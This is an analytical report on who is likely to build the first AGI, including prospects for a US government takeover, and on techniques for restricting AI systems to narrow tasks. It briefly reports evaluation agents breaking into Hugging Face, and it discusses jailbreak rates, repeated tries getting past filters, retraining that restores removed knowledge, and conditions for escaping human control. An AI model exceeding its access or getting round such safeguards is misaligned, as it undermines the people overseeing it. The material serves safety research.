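Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for expecting a takeover in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to match human AI researchers by about 2027 and then quickly improve itself into superintelligence. He argued that such a system could give one country a decisive military advantage, that a start-up could not protect it from Chinese spies, and that no government would leave a weapon that important to a chief executive. He expected officials to recognise the importance of AI suddenly, as they did with Covid-19 in early 2020, and the leading researchers to be working on a government project at a secure site by some time between late 2026 and 2028. He thought the companies might keep their formal independence, as aircraft manufacturers do when they work for the Pentagon.

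Officials have indeed become more alarmed. In June 2026 the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. But when the government thought it had found a dangerous flaw in a model that month, it restricted access, negotiated with the company and then let it sell the model again. The early end of Aschenbrenner's range of dates has arrived, and there is no government project. His later dates are still possible, and his view of how a takeover would begin looks more plausible than it did in 2024.

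Others want nationalisation for different reasons. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies, and the Trump administration reportedly held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares in the companies or a portion of their profits. Ackerman (2026) goes furthest in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*. He calls the technology a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs and wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies without paying for them. That act no longer includes a power to seize property, and the Constitution requires payment, so a president could not carry out his plan alone.

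These proposals could change who profits from AI without changing who runs the research. Owning half the shares would normally give a government a lot of control over a company, but a government that only wanted dividends could leave decisions to the managers.

### Why it might not

A government can often get what it needs by contract. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, which they buy from mostly private industries. They keep only the last steps secret, such as the design of a bomber or the plans for using it. If advanced AI is a general input like these, a military can buy the model, add its own secret data and tools, and let the company sell to everyone else.

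One reply is that a model's weights are more like the finished bomber than the electricity that powers the factory. A spy who steals them gets nearly all of the model's abilities at once. But a government can guard against theft by setting security rules and protecting the buildings, without owning the weights.

The argument from contracts also depends on competition. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because it had other suppliers. If AI-driven research put one company two years ahead, the government could no longer switch to a comparable supplier, and that company's terms of service would become a matter of national policy. Hegseth objected to a supplier having a veto even when he could replace it in six months, so a president who couldn't replace the supplier would be much more tempted to take over the company.

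A second difficulty is that the government has few people who could run a frontier training project, and it cannot force a company's researchers to stay. Many of them are foreign citizens, who generally cannot get a security clearance. Even willing employees would have to wait to be vetted; the Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for top-secret work. If the government seized the company over its staff's objections, it might have a very good model but few people able to build the next one.

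A takeover would also slow the work. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, argues that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support, and that competition does this better. Thierer applies this even to small federal shareholdings, which seems too strong, since Intel has kept its own managers while the government holds shares in it. A full takeover, though, could cause enough delay to defeat its purpose. If lawsuits, resignations and security checks held up the leading American project for six months, much of the American lead over China would disappear.

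The government could avoid some of this by changing as little as possible. It already owns Los Alamos, where a contractor employs the scientists and runs the laboratory. It could own an AI project the same way and leave the existing team in place, with the same pay. That would work best with the company's agreement, and a company might well agree if it were short of money or afraid of a rival.

### Would automated research make a takeover easier?

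The objection about staff assumes that a project's most valuable knowledge is in its researchers' heads. If AI agents did nearly all the research, more of that knowledge would be in the weights, which a government can copy, and in records of past experiments. Officials might then need the cooperation of only 50 researchers instead of 1,000, and the smaller group would be easier to persuade, hire and vet for security clearances.

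None of the research work that Anthropic measured in August 2026 was fully autonomous, so a government that took a company's model weights today would still need most of its staff. That could change quickly, and the company would know before the government did unless officials had access to its internal models.

Automation would also mean that a project loses more progress during a delay. If AI doubles the pace of research, a three-month interruption loses as much progress as a six-month one did before. So although automation reduces a government's need for staff, it also gives the government a stronger reason not to disturb a project that is going well, at least while a foreign rival is close behind.

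The government might also be able to get a frontier project without nationalising anything, which would be less disruptive. If a model could do its own research, the government might be able to keep improving a classified copy without waiting for the company's next version, while the company carried on as before. The government would still need an enormous number of chips. Seizing OpenAI or Anthropic would not provide them, because both companies rent theirs, so the government would have to get them from the cloud companies. The Defense Production Act may already let it put its own orders first.

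## What odds have been put on each kind of builder, and do they hold up?

Most forecasters expect a company to build the first AGI. In October 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave an 87 percent chance that a for-profit corporation would build it and an 11 percent chance that a government project would. An earlier workshop of forecasters and policy experts put the chance of a project led by the US government at 34 percent. Much of the difference comes from what each group counted as a government project.

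### Early guesses

In 2011 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian non-profit, said he was not very afraid of governments building AI first. He doubted that more staff or more computers would solve the problem. In online discussions in 2013, others thought a big organisation could succeed without any deep insight if it had enough researchers and computing power. They named Google, China, the NSA and the investment bank Goldman Sachs, and also worried about hedge funds. Some still hoped a small team with better philosophical ideas would build AI first.

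hairyfigment (2015), in *AI origin question*, listed eight possible origins for AGI, including an improved version of Apple's Siri, a program that trades stocks, an artificial programmer and a system that searches data for threats to national security. Another user replied that AGI would most likely come from people who were trying to build it, whether in universities, a government arms race or something in between. hairyfigment was sceptical because the people then trying seemed like "kooks". OpenAI announced its founding less than six weeks later.

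| Early guess | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google | One of the top three developers |
| Hedge funds | The Chinese fund High-Flyer created DeepSeek |
| The NSA, or a government arms race | No public evidence of a frontier project |
| Universities | Train many of the researchers but cannot afford frontier models |
| Small independent teams | MIRI never built an AGI; DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic started small and then took money from much larger companies |

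The people who expected computing power to drive AI progress were right about the method but less successful at predicting who the builders would be, partly because two of today's top three developers did not exist in 2013.

### Two surveys of AGI projects

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 active projects. Most were academic or corporate, and almost all were in the United States or an allied country. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the search and found 72 projects in 37 countries. About half belonged to private corporations, and academic institutions came second. Almost half were in the United States and five were in China. Nine had military connections, mostly through basic research.

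Neither of the two surveys published by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) found a large government project. GCRI concluded that governments might matter mainly as regulators of private work, and that conclusion has held up well so far.

The 2020 list included three of the five American developers with the most compute at the end of 2025: OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook (now Meta), through a project called CommAI. It also included Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent, but not Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek or Moonshot, which did not exist yet. A reader of the survey could have guessed the right kind of organisation and the right country, but could not have named the company with the top-ranked model of November 2026.

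Turning the counts into odds would also have been a mistake. If all 72 projects had an equal chance, OpenAI and DeepMind together would have had less than 3 percent. Size was a better guide, though not a reliable one. The four largest projects were OpenAI, DeepMind and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne that have since ended, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The survey also classed OpenAI as a non-profit, which shows that a builder's type can change.

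Searches like these miss some projects. Using better methods, Fitzgerald and colleagues found that 70 projects had been active in 2017, more than a third of which Baum had missed. They relied on public information and searched mostly in English, so the projects they missed are most likely to be secret or Chinese.

### How often the US government has controlled major inventions

Another way to estimate the odds is to ask who controlled important technologies in the past. Bill Anderson-Samways, a policy researcher, listed innovations from 1886 to 2023 that resemble AGI in some way. Some, like the computer, spread through the whole economy. Others were ambitious goals of a scientific field, or had both civilian and military uses. The list totals 27.5 cases because some count only in part.

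The US government controlled 7.7 of the 27.5 cases, meaning that it could make at least half of the important decisions. That gives a base rate of 28 percent. There is no clear downward trend, although one could be hard to detect with so few cases.

The rate was higher in wartime. During the two world wars and the Cold War, the government controlled 5.37 of 15.5 innovations, or 35 percent. In the remaining years it controlled 2.33 of 12, or 19 percent. A weighted average of the two rates is about 30 percent if the United States and China spend the next decade in a cold war, and about 20 percent if the decade is peaceful.

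Cost also seems to matter. For innovations that would cost more than a billion dollars today, after scaling for the size of the economy, the government controlled 3 of 8, or 38 percent. For cheaper ones it controlled 4.7 of 19.5, or 24 percent. AGI will probably be expensive, so it makes sense to give the expensive cases more weight. If each of them counts three times, the calculation is:

(3 × 3 + 4.7) ÷ (3 × 8 + 19.5) = 13.7 ÷ 43.5 ≈ 31 percent

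The choice of three is arbitrary but hardly matters, because any weighting of the two groups gives a result between 24 and 38 percent.

The small sample matters more. Even if the 27.5 cases were a random draw from all comparable inventions, chance alone would leave a 90 percent range of roughly 16 to 44 percent. The split by cost is especially unreliable because it includes only eight expensive projects. If the government had controlled two of them instead of three, the rate would be 25 percent, almost the same as for cheap projects.

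Some of the labels are also doubtful. The list scores government control of the aeroplane as zero because the Wright brothers worked for themselves, but in the Second World War, Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all built aircraft for the government. The list also gives a zero to the decoding of the human genome, which the US government started, largely paid for and directed. Changing both scores to one raises the overall rate to 9.7 ÷ 27.5, or 35 percent.

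The same two changes weaken the comparison between war and peace more. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 and the genome project finished in 2003, both peacetime years by the list's definition. The peacetime rate therefore rises from 19 percent to 4.33 ÷ 12, or 36 percent, and the difference from wartime disappears. Dating the aeroplane instead to the Second World War, when the government took charge of production, gives rates of 39 percent in war and 30 percent in peace.

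The whole list has this dating problem, because it records some technologies at the first scientific breakthrough and others at the first large-scale use. If it treated AI as it treats the Wright brothers' work, it would count the academics who devised neural networks in the 1940s and 1950s as the ones who control AI. Nobody knows which stage will matter for AGI, so mixing stages may be tolerable, but it is one more reason to treat 28 percent as a rough guide.

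### The workshop estimate

For *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney later asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy to imagine that an American developer builds the first AI system that makes AI research ten times faster, and does so by the end of 2035. They then asked how likely the government would be to lead the project. The government counted as leading only if it decided when training started and stopped and also acquired the finished model.

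The average answer was 34 percent, with a 90 percent range of 11 to 61 percent. The policy experts averaged 40 percent and the forecasters 28 percent. Participants thought the most likely form was a consortium of several laboratories coordinated by the government (14 percent), followed by a voluntary contract with one company (9 percent). They gave 4 percent each to a government laboratory and to nationalisation partway through, and 3 percent to legal compulsion. If there were such a project, they thought there was a 46 percent chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would run it.

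Several participants expected rivalry with China to push the government towards leading a project, but four pointed out that the system might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government had organised anything. Three thought officials were more likely to acquire a model after a company had finished it, which would not count as the government leading a project.

The participants also saw historical rates for 35 American innovations, which Anderson-Samways and Delaney had sorted into overlapping groups. The government had led 23 percent of past AI developments, 40 percent of general-purpose technologies, 57 percent of technologies with civilian and military uses, 63 percent of ambitious scientific projects and 78 percent of very expensive projects. A statistical model that treats the groups as equally informative gives a 59 percent chance that the government will lead AI development.

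The 59 percent is about twice the 28 percent from the earlier list, probably mainly because the later list leaves out foreign inventions. The 28 percent is the US government's share of innovations made anywhere, while the 59 percent applies only to a system built in the United States. The very expensive projects also raise the later figure. Past AI developments, the most similar cases, gave the lowest rate.

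Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates slightly after seeing these rates. People who began with high estimates ended with high ones, and the discussion did not bring the group's estimates closer together or make participants more certain. The average of 34 percent therefore doesn't show how much they disagreed.

### What the markets show

Manifold is a site where people bet with play money. By November 2025, 60 traders had bet on its question *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* They put OpenAI at 29 percent, Google at 24, Anthropic at 12, xAI at 10, Meta at 6 and any other company at 10. They gave a government or group of governments 9 percent, and universities, non-profits and independent researchers 0.7 percent combined.

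The winner must be the first to publicly show an AI that performs at least as well as human professionals in 95 percent of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. A consensus among AI researchers that someone has built AGI would override that test. If nobody succeeds by 2030, the winner is whoever has made the most progress. A secret military system would not count unless its owners revealed it. Work that a private company does with government money counts for the company, so the 9 percent leaves out some forms of government control.

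Metaculus asks a separate yes-or-no question about each kind of builder. In November 2025, 92 forecasters put the chance that the first AGI will come from a university research group at 4 percent. The forecast for a non-profit was 10 percent at that time. Together with the October 2026 figures for corporations and governments, these add up to 112 percent. The total can exceed 100 percent because different people answered on different dates and because the categories overlap. For instance, a non-profit foundation controls OpenAI's for-profit company, and a company could build AGI as part of a government project.

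Metaculus forecasters put the odds of a government project at 10 percent in November 2025. Their forecast moved by only one point over the next year, even though officials blocked two of Anthropic's models and threatened to compel production. Either forecasters thought these events had little bearing on who would build AGI, or few of them came back to update their answers. The second is quite possible, since only 97 people had answered by October 2026. The question opened in 2021 and isn't scheduled to resolve until 2099, so forecasters have little reason to keep their answers current.

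The figures for individual companies have moved more. In Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), Google's parent company, Alphabet, began at about 35 percent, OpenAI at 21 and Anthropic at 18. By June 2026, Alphabet was at 33 percent, Anthropic at 26 and OpenAI at 22. Which company is the favourite also depends on how the question is worded. The Information found two other Manifold markets in which Google DeepMind was ahead.

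These forecasts are closer to the workshop's 34 percent than they look. More than two thirds of that figure was for consortia, contracts and compulsion, under which private companies might still do the research. The workshop's estimate for a government laboratory or a nationalised project was only 8 percent, close to the 9 percent on Manifold and the 11 percent on Metaculus. So the forecasters roughly agree that government employees are unlikely to build the first AGI. It is less certain whether a company will build it under government direction, and the markets mostly do not cover that question.

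### When there is no clear first builder

Suppose in March company A has an internal model that makes its research ten times faster, and tells nobody. In May company B releases a model that can do 95 percent of remote jobs. In August company C demonstrates a system that can also control a robot well enough to assemble a model car. Company A would be first by the workshop's definition and company B by Manifold's. Company C would be first under Metaculus's main question about the date of general AI, whose tests include assembling a model car.

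Other markets depend on what companies choose to announce. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* pays out if a company officially states that it has achieved AGI, whether or not it has. A boastful company could therefore trigger the payout before a more cautious company with a better system. Traders put the chance of such a statement before 2029 at 64 percent.

Such muddles are likely, because the top three American developers have been overtaking one another within weeks or months. If they all cross the same threshold within six months, which one is first may depend on release schedules and be a poor guide to who has the most power. Who builds advanced AI first would matter much more if AI-driven research turned a two-month lead into a two-year lead.

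For an agreement or a law, knowing who will build AGI within a year of the first builder is often more useful than knowing who will be first. If Chinese developers stay several months behind, a Chinese company could have only a small chance of building AGI first but a good chance of building it within the following year.

### A combined estimate

We can combine the history and the present evidence to roughly estimate the odds for each kind of builder. The event we are estimating is the arrival of the first AGI by the end of 2035, whether or not its builder announces it. The hardest part is estimating the chance that the US government will control the project.

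The calculation starts with the historical rate, which is 31 percent in the middle case. The low case uses 20 percent, for a peaceful decade, and the high case uses 44 percent, the top of the sampling range. Dividing the chance that the event happens by the chance that it does not converts each percentage to odds. A 31 percent chance is 0.31 ÷ 0.69, or odds of 0.45.

Two pieces of evidence then change the odds. The first is that by December 2026 there was no public sign of a government frontier project. We would expect this if a company is going to build AGI independently. It is less likely if the government is going to be in control, but still possible, since officials could take over late or work in secret. The middle case assumes that one in four government-controlled projects would show no public sign at this stage, so it multiplies the odds of government control by a quarter. The low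 case multiplies them by an eighth, and the high case by a half.

The other piece of evidence, by contrast, favours government control. In 2026 American officials showed that they would restrict a leading model within days and threaten a company that refused their terms. The middle case treats this behaviour as one and a half times as likely if the government is heading towards control as if it is not. All of these multipliers are judgements, and readers can substitute their own.

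| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical rate | 20% | 31% | 44% |
| The same rate as odds | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| No sign of a government project | × 1/8 | × 1/4 | × 1/2 |
| Officials' actions in 2026 | × 1 | × 1.5 | × 2 |
| Resulting odds | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| Resulting chance | 3% | 14% | 44% |

The outer columns are too extreme because they are calculated as if all three judgements were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range narrows to about 6 to 30 percent.

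The calculation assumes a 3 to 15 percent chance for China. Chinese developers are behind and have far fewer chips, but the gap could close if the leading American developers paused or a Chinese laboratory made an important discovery. Half of China's chance goes to state-controlled projects, because Beijing could take over a domestic company within days. Other builders, including universities, non-profits and those in other countries, get 1 to 5 percent, in line with the low figures on Manifold and Metaculus. American companies outside state control get the rest.

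| Builder of the first AGI | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| American company outside state control | 60–85% |
| Project under US government control | 6–30% |
| Chinese company outside state control | 2–8% |
| Project under Chinese state control | 2–8% |
| Anyone else | 1–5% |

The estimate for the US government depends most on when AGI arrives. If it arrives in 2028, a government that has not visibly started has little time to take control, so a multiplier of an eighth is reasonable. With the other middle assumptions, the chance is then about 8 percent. If AGI takes until 2035, officials have years to set up a consortium or take over a company. The absence of a project in 2026 is then much weaker evidence, and a multiplier of a half raises the chance to about 25 percent.

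## How can a capable system be limited to narrow tasks?

Developers can limit what an AI system knows, what it can do or what goal it pursues. Limits on knowledge last longest when developers impose them during training, but researchers have tested this approach mostly on models far smaller than those at the frontier. Limits added to a finished model cost less, but are easier for an attacker, the developer or a government that takes over the project to undo.

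### Three meanings of "narrow"

According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), an agent needs some intelligence, some freedom to act and some goal. A system can be narrow in any of these respects, by knowing only a few fields, having few available actions, or having a bounded goal, meaning one that ends with a particular task.

| System | Knowledge | Freedom to act | Goal |
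|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | One board game | Chooses moves | Win the game |
| Driving system | Roads and traffic | Controls a car among people | Finish the journey |
| Base model, before post-training | Most subjects people write about | Produces text | None |
| Claude Code | Most subjects people write about | Edits files and runs programs | Finish the user's task |

Only AlphaGo is narrow in every column. A driving system knows much less than a base model, but it can kill someone directly, while the base model can only produce text. Claude Code usually has a bounded goal, but a bounded goal is a weak limit by itself, because a system with broad knowledge and many possible actions may do unexpected things to finish a small task. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 did so during an evaluation.

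Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs all three properties to escape human control, so removing any one of them would prevent most such disasters. This reasoning does not apply to misuse, because someone who wants to make a weapon already has a goal and can act on it, and may lack only the knowledge.

### Training on a single task

The oldest way to make a narrow system is to train it only on data for its task. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 mainly on about 170,000 protein structures measured in laboratories. It learned to predict where each atom in a protein would be from the protein's amino acid sequence. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Neither system learned to write software or hold a conversation, so no prompt can make them do either.

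A narrow system can still be dangerous within its own field. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had changed a drug-design program to reward toxic molecules instead of penalising them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their scoring threshold, including the nerve agent VX.

Developers can also give a narrow system more freedom to act, for instance by letting it operate a laboratory robot. Bengio and colleagues think such agents might be safe if their actions stay within their field, but warn that several agents could collude.

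The larger limitation is that this method needs a well-defined task and many examples with known answers. Biologists spent decades measuring protein structures, but nobody has a comparable collection of correct answers for running a hospital.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can try to keep a general model ignorant of one dangerous subject by removing that subject from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

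Their filter began with a keyword search, using a list of technical terms that another language model extracted from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of those terms and stayed in the training data. The strictest version of the filter discarded the rest. A milder version did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion it passed these documents to a small classifier and kept the ones classified as harmless. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much compute as the training.

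It was hard to measure how little the filtered models knew, because always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and also used a version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and the team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

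The team then tried to teach the filtered models the science they had missed, with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens. The models substantially resisted this throughout, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. But the team's attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, so a government or a well-funded group could try a much larger one.

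The filter helped much less when the team supplied the missing knowledge in the prompt. They prepared 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. The models lacked the facts but could still read a passage and answer questions about it. A technique called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, stopped them from using the abstract. No defence worked when the team both trained the models further and gave them the abstract.

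A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search can also read the results, so the model may add little. That is persuasive for a single fact, but less so for a few hundred technical papers, which a good model can read and combine much faster than a novice can.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) makes the filter more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, since a harmless page can contain a dangerous sentence. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the rest of biology. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the result matched an unfiltered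 model trained with about one 30th of the compute. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and it could still learn to refuse medical requests.

The effect grew with the size of the model. By outside estimates, OpenAI used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4. One 7,000th of that is about 3 × 10²¹, which is close to the estimates for GPT-2, OpenAI's much weaker model from 2019. If the ratio held at that size, a filtered GPT-4 would be about as good at medicine as GPT-2. However, the models in these experiments were far smaller than GPT-4. Several frontier developers say they filter their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had said precisely what they removed or how well it worked.

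Filtering suits subjects that a developer can separate from useful knowledge. Cybersecurity is harder to separate, because a model that can find software flaws to repair them can also find flaws to exploit. Removing everything relevant to hacking would also remove much of the model's programming ability.

### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Unlearning starts with a finished model, which is cheaper than training a new one. The developer collects one set of examples of the unwanted knowledge and another of what the model should keep. Further training then makes the model worse on the first set while preserving its performance on the second.

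Unlearning often hides knowledge without erasing it. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) reviews evidence that unlearning can activate dormant parameters that suppress the knowledge. Training on harmless material can bring the knowledge back, as can quantisation, a routine step in which a developer stores the weights less precisely to save memory.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model's outputs are poor evidence that it lacks a capability, even if they perfectly match those of a model without it. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, even on Korean text. Finally, they trained both on Korean for 500 steps. The bilingual model learned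 it much faster, so its weights must have retained something useful that its outputs no longer showed.

A third model started with random weights and also learned to copy the English-only model. It then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model itself. This suggests that one remedy is to unlearn the knowledge and then distill the result into a new network. The new network may not pick up an ability that the original model's outputs no longer show.

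Training a new network takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues tried damaging the unlearned model's weights with random noise and then training it to copy the undamaged version, a technique called distillation. At the strongest setting, this was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60 to 80 percent of the compute. The team had to label only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data. The method still depends on the unlearning that comes before it. In an arithmetic test, distillation helped less after one unlearning method that had also damaged skills the team wanted to keep.

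Developers can also list what a model should keep and make it forget everything else. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) did this to make a medical model in *Exclusive Unlearning*. They had a general model generate text of all kinds, then trained it to be as uncertain as possible about that text while also training it on medical questions and answers. On their largest model, which had 7 billion parameters, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) fell from 29 percent to 0.3 percent. The model's average score on medical questions fell from 51 to 48 percent.

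When the team trained the same model on medicine without the forgetting step, the jailbreaks worked 46 percent of the time. A company that specialises a general model in the usual way may therefore get a product that looks narrow but is easier to misuse than the original. Sasaki and colleagues recommend their method for single-field products and say it suits general-purpose models less well. The jailbreaks tested only what a user can do with prompts, whereas an attacker who has the weights can retrain the model.

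### Storing knowledge in parts that can be deleted

During training, a developer can influence where in the network a model stores a particular kind of knowledge. Training adjusts the weights according to a signal called a gradient. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) add extra units to a network. When the training text concerns an unwanted subject, they partly or fully block the gradient in the rest of the network. The model learns most of that subject in the extra units, which the developer deletes after training.

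Routing can work even when the developer has labelled only some of the unwanted material. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a chosen part of the network, and related words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" ended up there too. With data filtering, by contrast, the model learns freely from every document the filter misses. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method that removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia and kept more of the model's other knowledge than filtering did. Unlabelled biology text still mainly changed the part of the network reserved for biology.

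The most developed version lets a developer switch subjects on and off. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language. A developer could turn on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. Offering five such variants takes one training run with this method, whereas filtering the training data would require training five models.

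In a simpler test with children's stories, the modular model kept 95 percent of the baseline's effective training compute on topics that were switched on, compared with 96 percent for separately filtered models. For one topic that was switched off, the figures were 61 and 65 percent. The method's results remained close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. With a module off, the model resisted retraining about as well as one that had never seen the subject. But the retraining used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect a much larger attack to recover some of the knowledge.

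Anyone who has the complete model can turn every module back on. A thief who stole the weights or a government that seized the company would get the virology module too. The developer would have to delete that module before publishing an open-weight version.

### Building a predictor that does not act

Yoshua Bengio's proposed system, Scientist AI, would have broad knowledge but no goals. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions.

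The world model gives each theory a weight based on how well it fits the data and how simple it is. For two theories that fit equally well, each extra bit of information needed to write one down halves its weight. The inference machine then averages the theories' predictions. Suppose someone asks whether a new drug will damage the liver. One theory has a weight of 60 percent and puts the risk at 1 percent, and the other has a weight of 40 percent and puts the risk at 30 percent. The answer is:

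(0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 30) = 12.6 percent

A system that used only the likelier theory would have answered 1 percent, which is dangerously overconfident.

Nobody could average over every possible theory, so the inference machine is a neural network that learns to approximate that average. It can train on examples that the world model generates, much as AlphaGo trained on games generated from the rules of Go. Playing Go well takes a large network, even though the rules fit on a page.

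Scientist AI would also record that someone wrote a sentence and estimate separately whether the sentence is true, whereas an ordinary language model learns to continue a document as its author would, including any lies. Scientist AI would keep no memory from one question to the next, and its training would never reward it for what happens in the world after it answers.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to show that such training would rarely produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Their main result has the form:

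chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones that do equally well on the training objective. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

Those numbers are only an illustration. The case for a small *R* is that a harmful plan would need many coordinated errors, which chance rarely produces. The case for a small *C* is that nothing in the training rewards the consequences of an answer. Both arguments are plausible, but no finished system exists in which to measure either quantity. The 2026 paper also has no finished method for turning ordinary text into the form the predictor needs. Its guarantee does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or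 agents built on top of the predictor.

A predictor can also affect events without having a goal. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause depositors to withdraw their money, so the bank fails. A forecast that it will survive may also come true. Bengio and colleagues have the predictor estimate the effects of each possible answer and leave the choice to separate software with written rules. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that this software must then choose between several valid answers. Whoever writes its rules has some influence over whether the bank fails.

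Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in 2025 to build the system. It started with $40 million, about as much as OpenAI plans to spend on compute every seven hours in 2026. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The system will first be used as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

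### Splitting the work among services

Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) that a collection of limited systems could do the work people expect from AGI. He called this comprehensive AI services. Each service does a particular task with limited time and resources, then delivers its result. To develop a vaccine, one service might search the literature, another propose designs, another predict side effects and another plan the trial. People could decide after each step what to do next.

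A service with a narrow task may still need broad knowledge. A superhuman translator would have to know a lot about history, law and engineering, but its only task would be to translate. This method therefore limits a system's goals and actions more than its knowledge.

Drexler's January 2019 slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, extend the idea to AI research. Research and development consists of tasks, so services could automate it, including the creation of new services. The collection as a whole would then be general because it could produce a service for any new task. Customers could still order an agent, but progress would not depend on one.

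Drexler was right that AI could take over research one task at a time, as it is now doing at the leading companies, but those companies mostly use general models. Running four copies of one model as four services limits each copy's assignment but not its abilities. The copies are also likely to share faults, which makes them poor checks on one another.

The limits weaken further if someone connects the services and removes the people in between. Software that passes each result to the next service until it reaches some larger goal is an agent. Demand for such software is strong because many customers would rather ask for a result than approve each step.

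### Filters and permissions on a general model

Developers can also restrict how people use a general model without reducing its abilities. They usually train the model to refuse certain requests and then add separate checks. One classifier may check each request before it reaches the model, and another may check the answer before it reaches the user. If the model is an agent, permissions determine which files, programs and websites it can use. Roland and colleagues cite the security principle of least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access it needs for its task.

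These limits are easy to adjust for different customers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the ability remains in the model. If a filter stops 99 percent of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A stricter filter would lower that chance but also block more legitimate work, as happened when Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's safeguards. A developer can close the accounts of people who keep trying, but not if those people are running the model on their own computers.

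Permissions are harder to bypass with a clever prompt, because ordinary software enforces them. An agent without a network connection cannot send a file to anyone, whatever prompt it receives. But the software may have flaws, and the people who set the permissions may be careless.

Filters and permissions also work only as long as the builder is willing to keep them. A customer may want fewer limits, as the Pentagon did, and a developer or government that controls the weights can remove the filters.

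### Does general ability appear unasked?

Some people doubt that any of these limits on knowledge can last. They argue that a system trained to do very hard tasks will become generally capable whether or not its developer wants it to.

There is some evidence that abilities can spread further than developers intended. Rathi and Radford recount that GPT-2 learned basic French even though OpenAI trained it on English documents that contained only occasional French phrases. Cloud and colleagues found that a small network trained to compress and redraw five of the ten handwritten digits could also redraw the other five, which it had never seen.

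In both cases, though, the new ability was close to something in the training data. GPT-2's training data included a little French, and handwritten digits share many of the same strokes. AlphaGo became better than any human at a very hard game without learning to do anything else, so training on a difficult task is not enough to make a system general. The breadth of the training seems to matter more. Predicting text from across the internet benefits from knowledge of nearly everything people discuss, while predicting the shape of a protein does not require most of that knowledge.

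The argument is stronger for jobs that are broad. A system that could run a company would need to plan, write, calculate and understand people. A developer could leave out virology, but would have to keep most of the abilities that make a system general.

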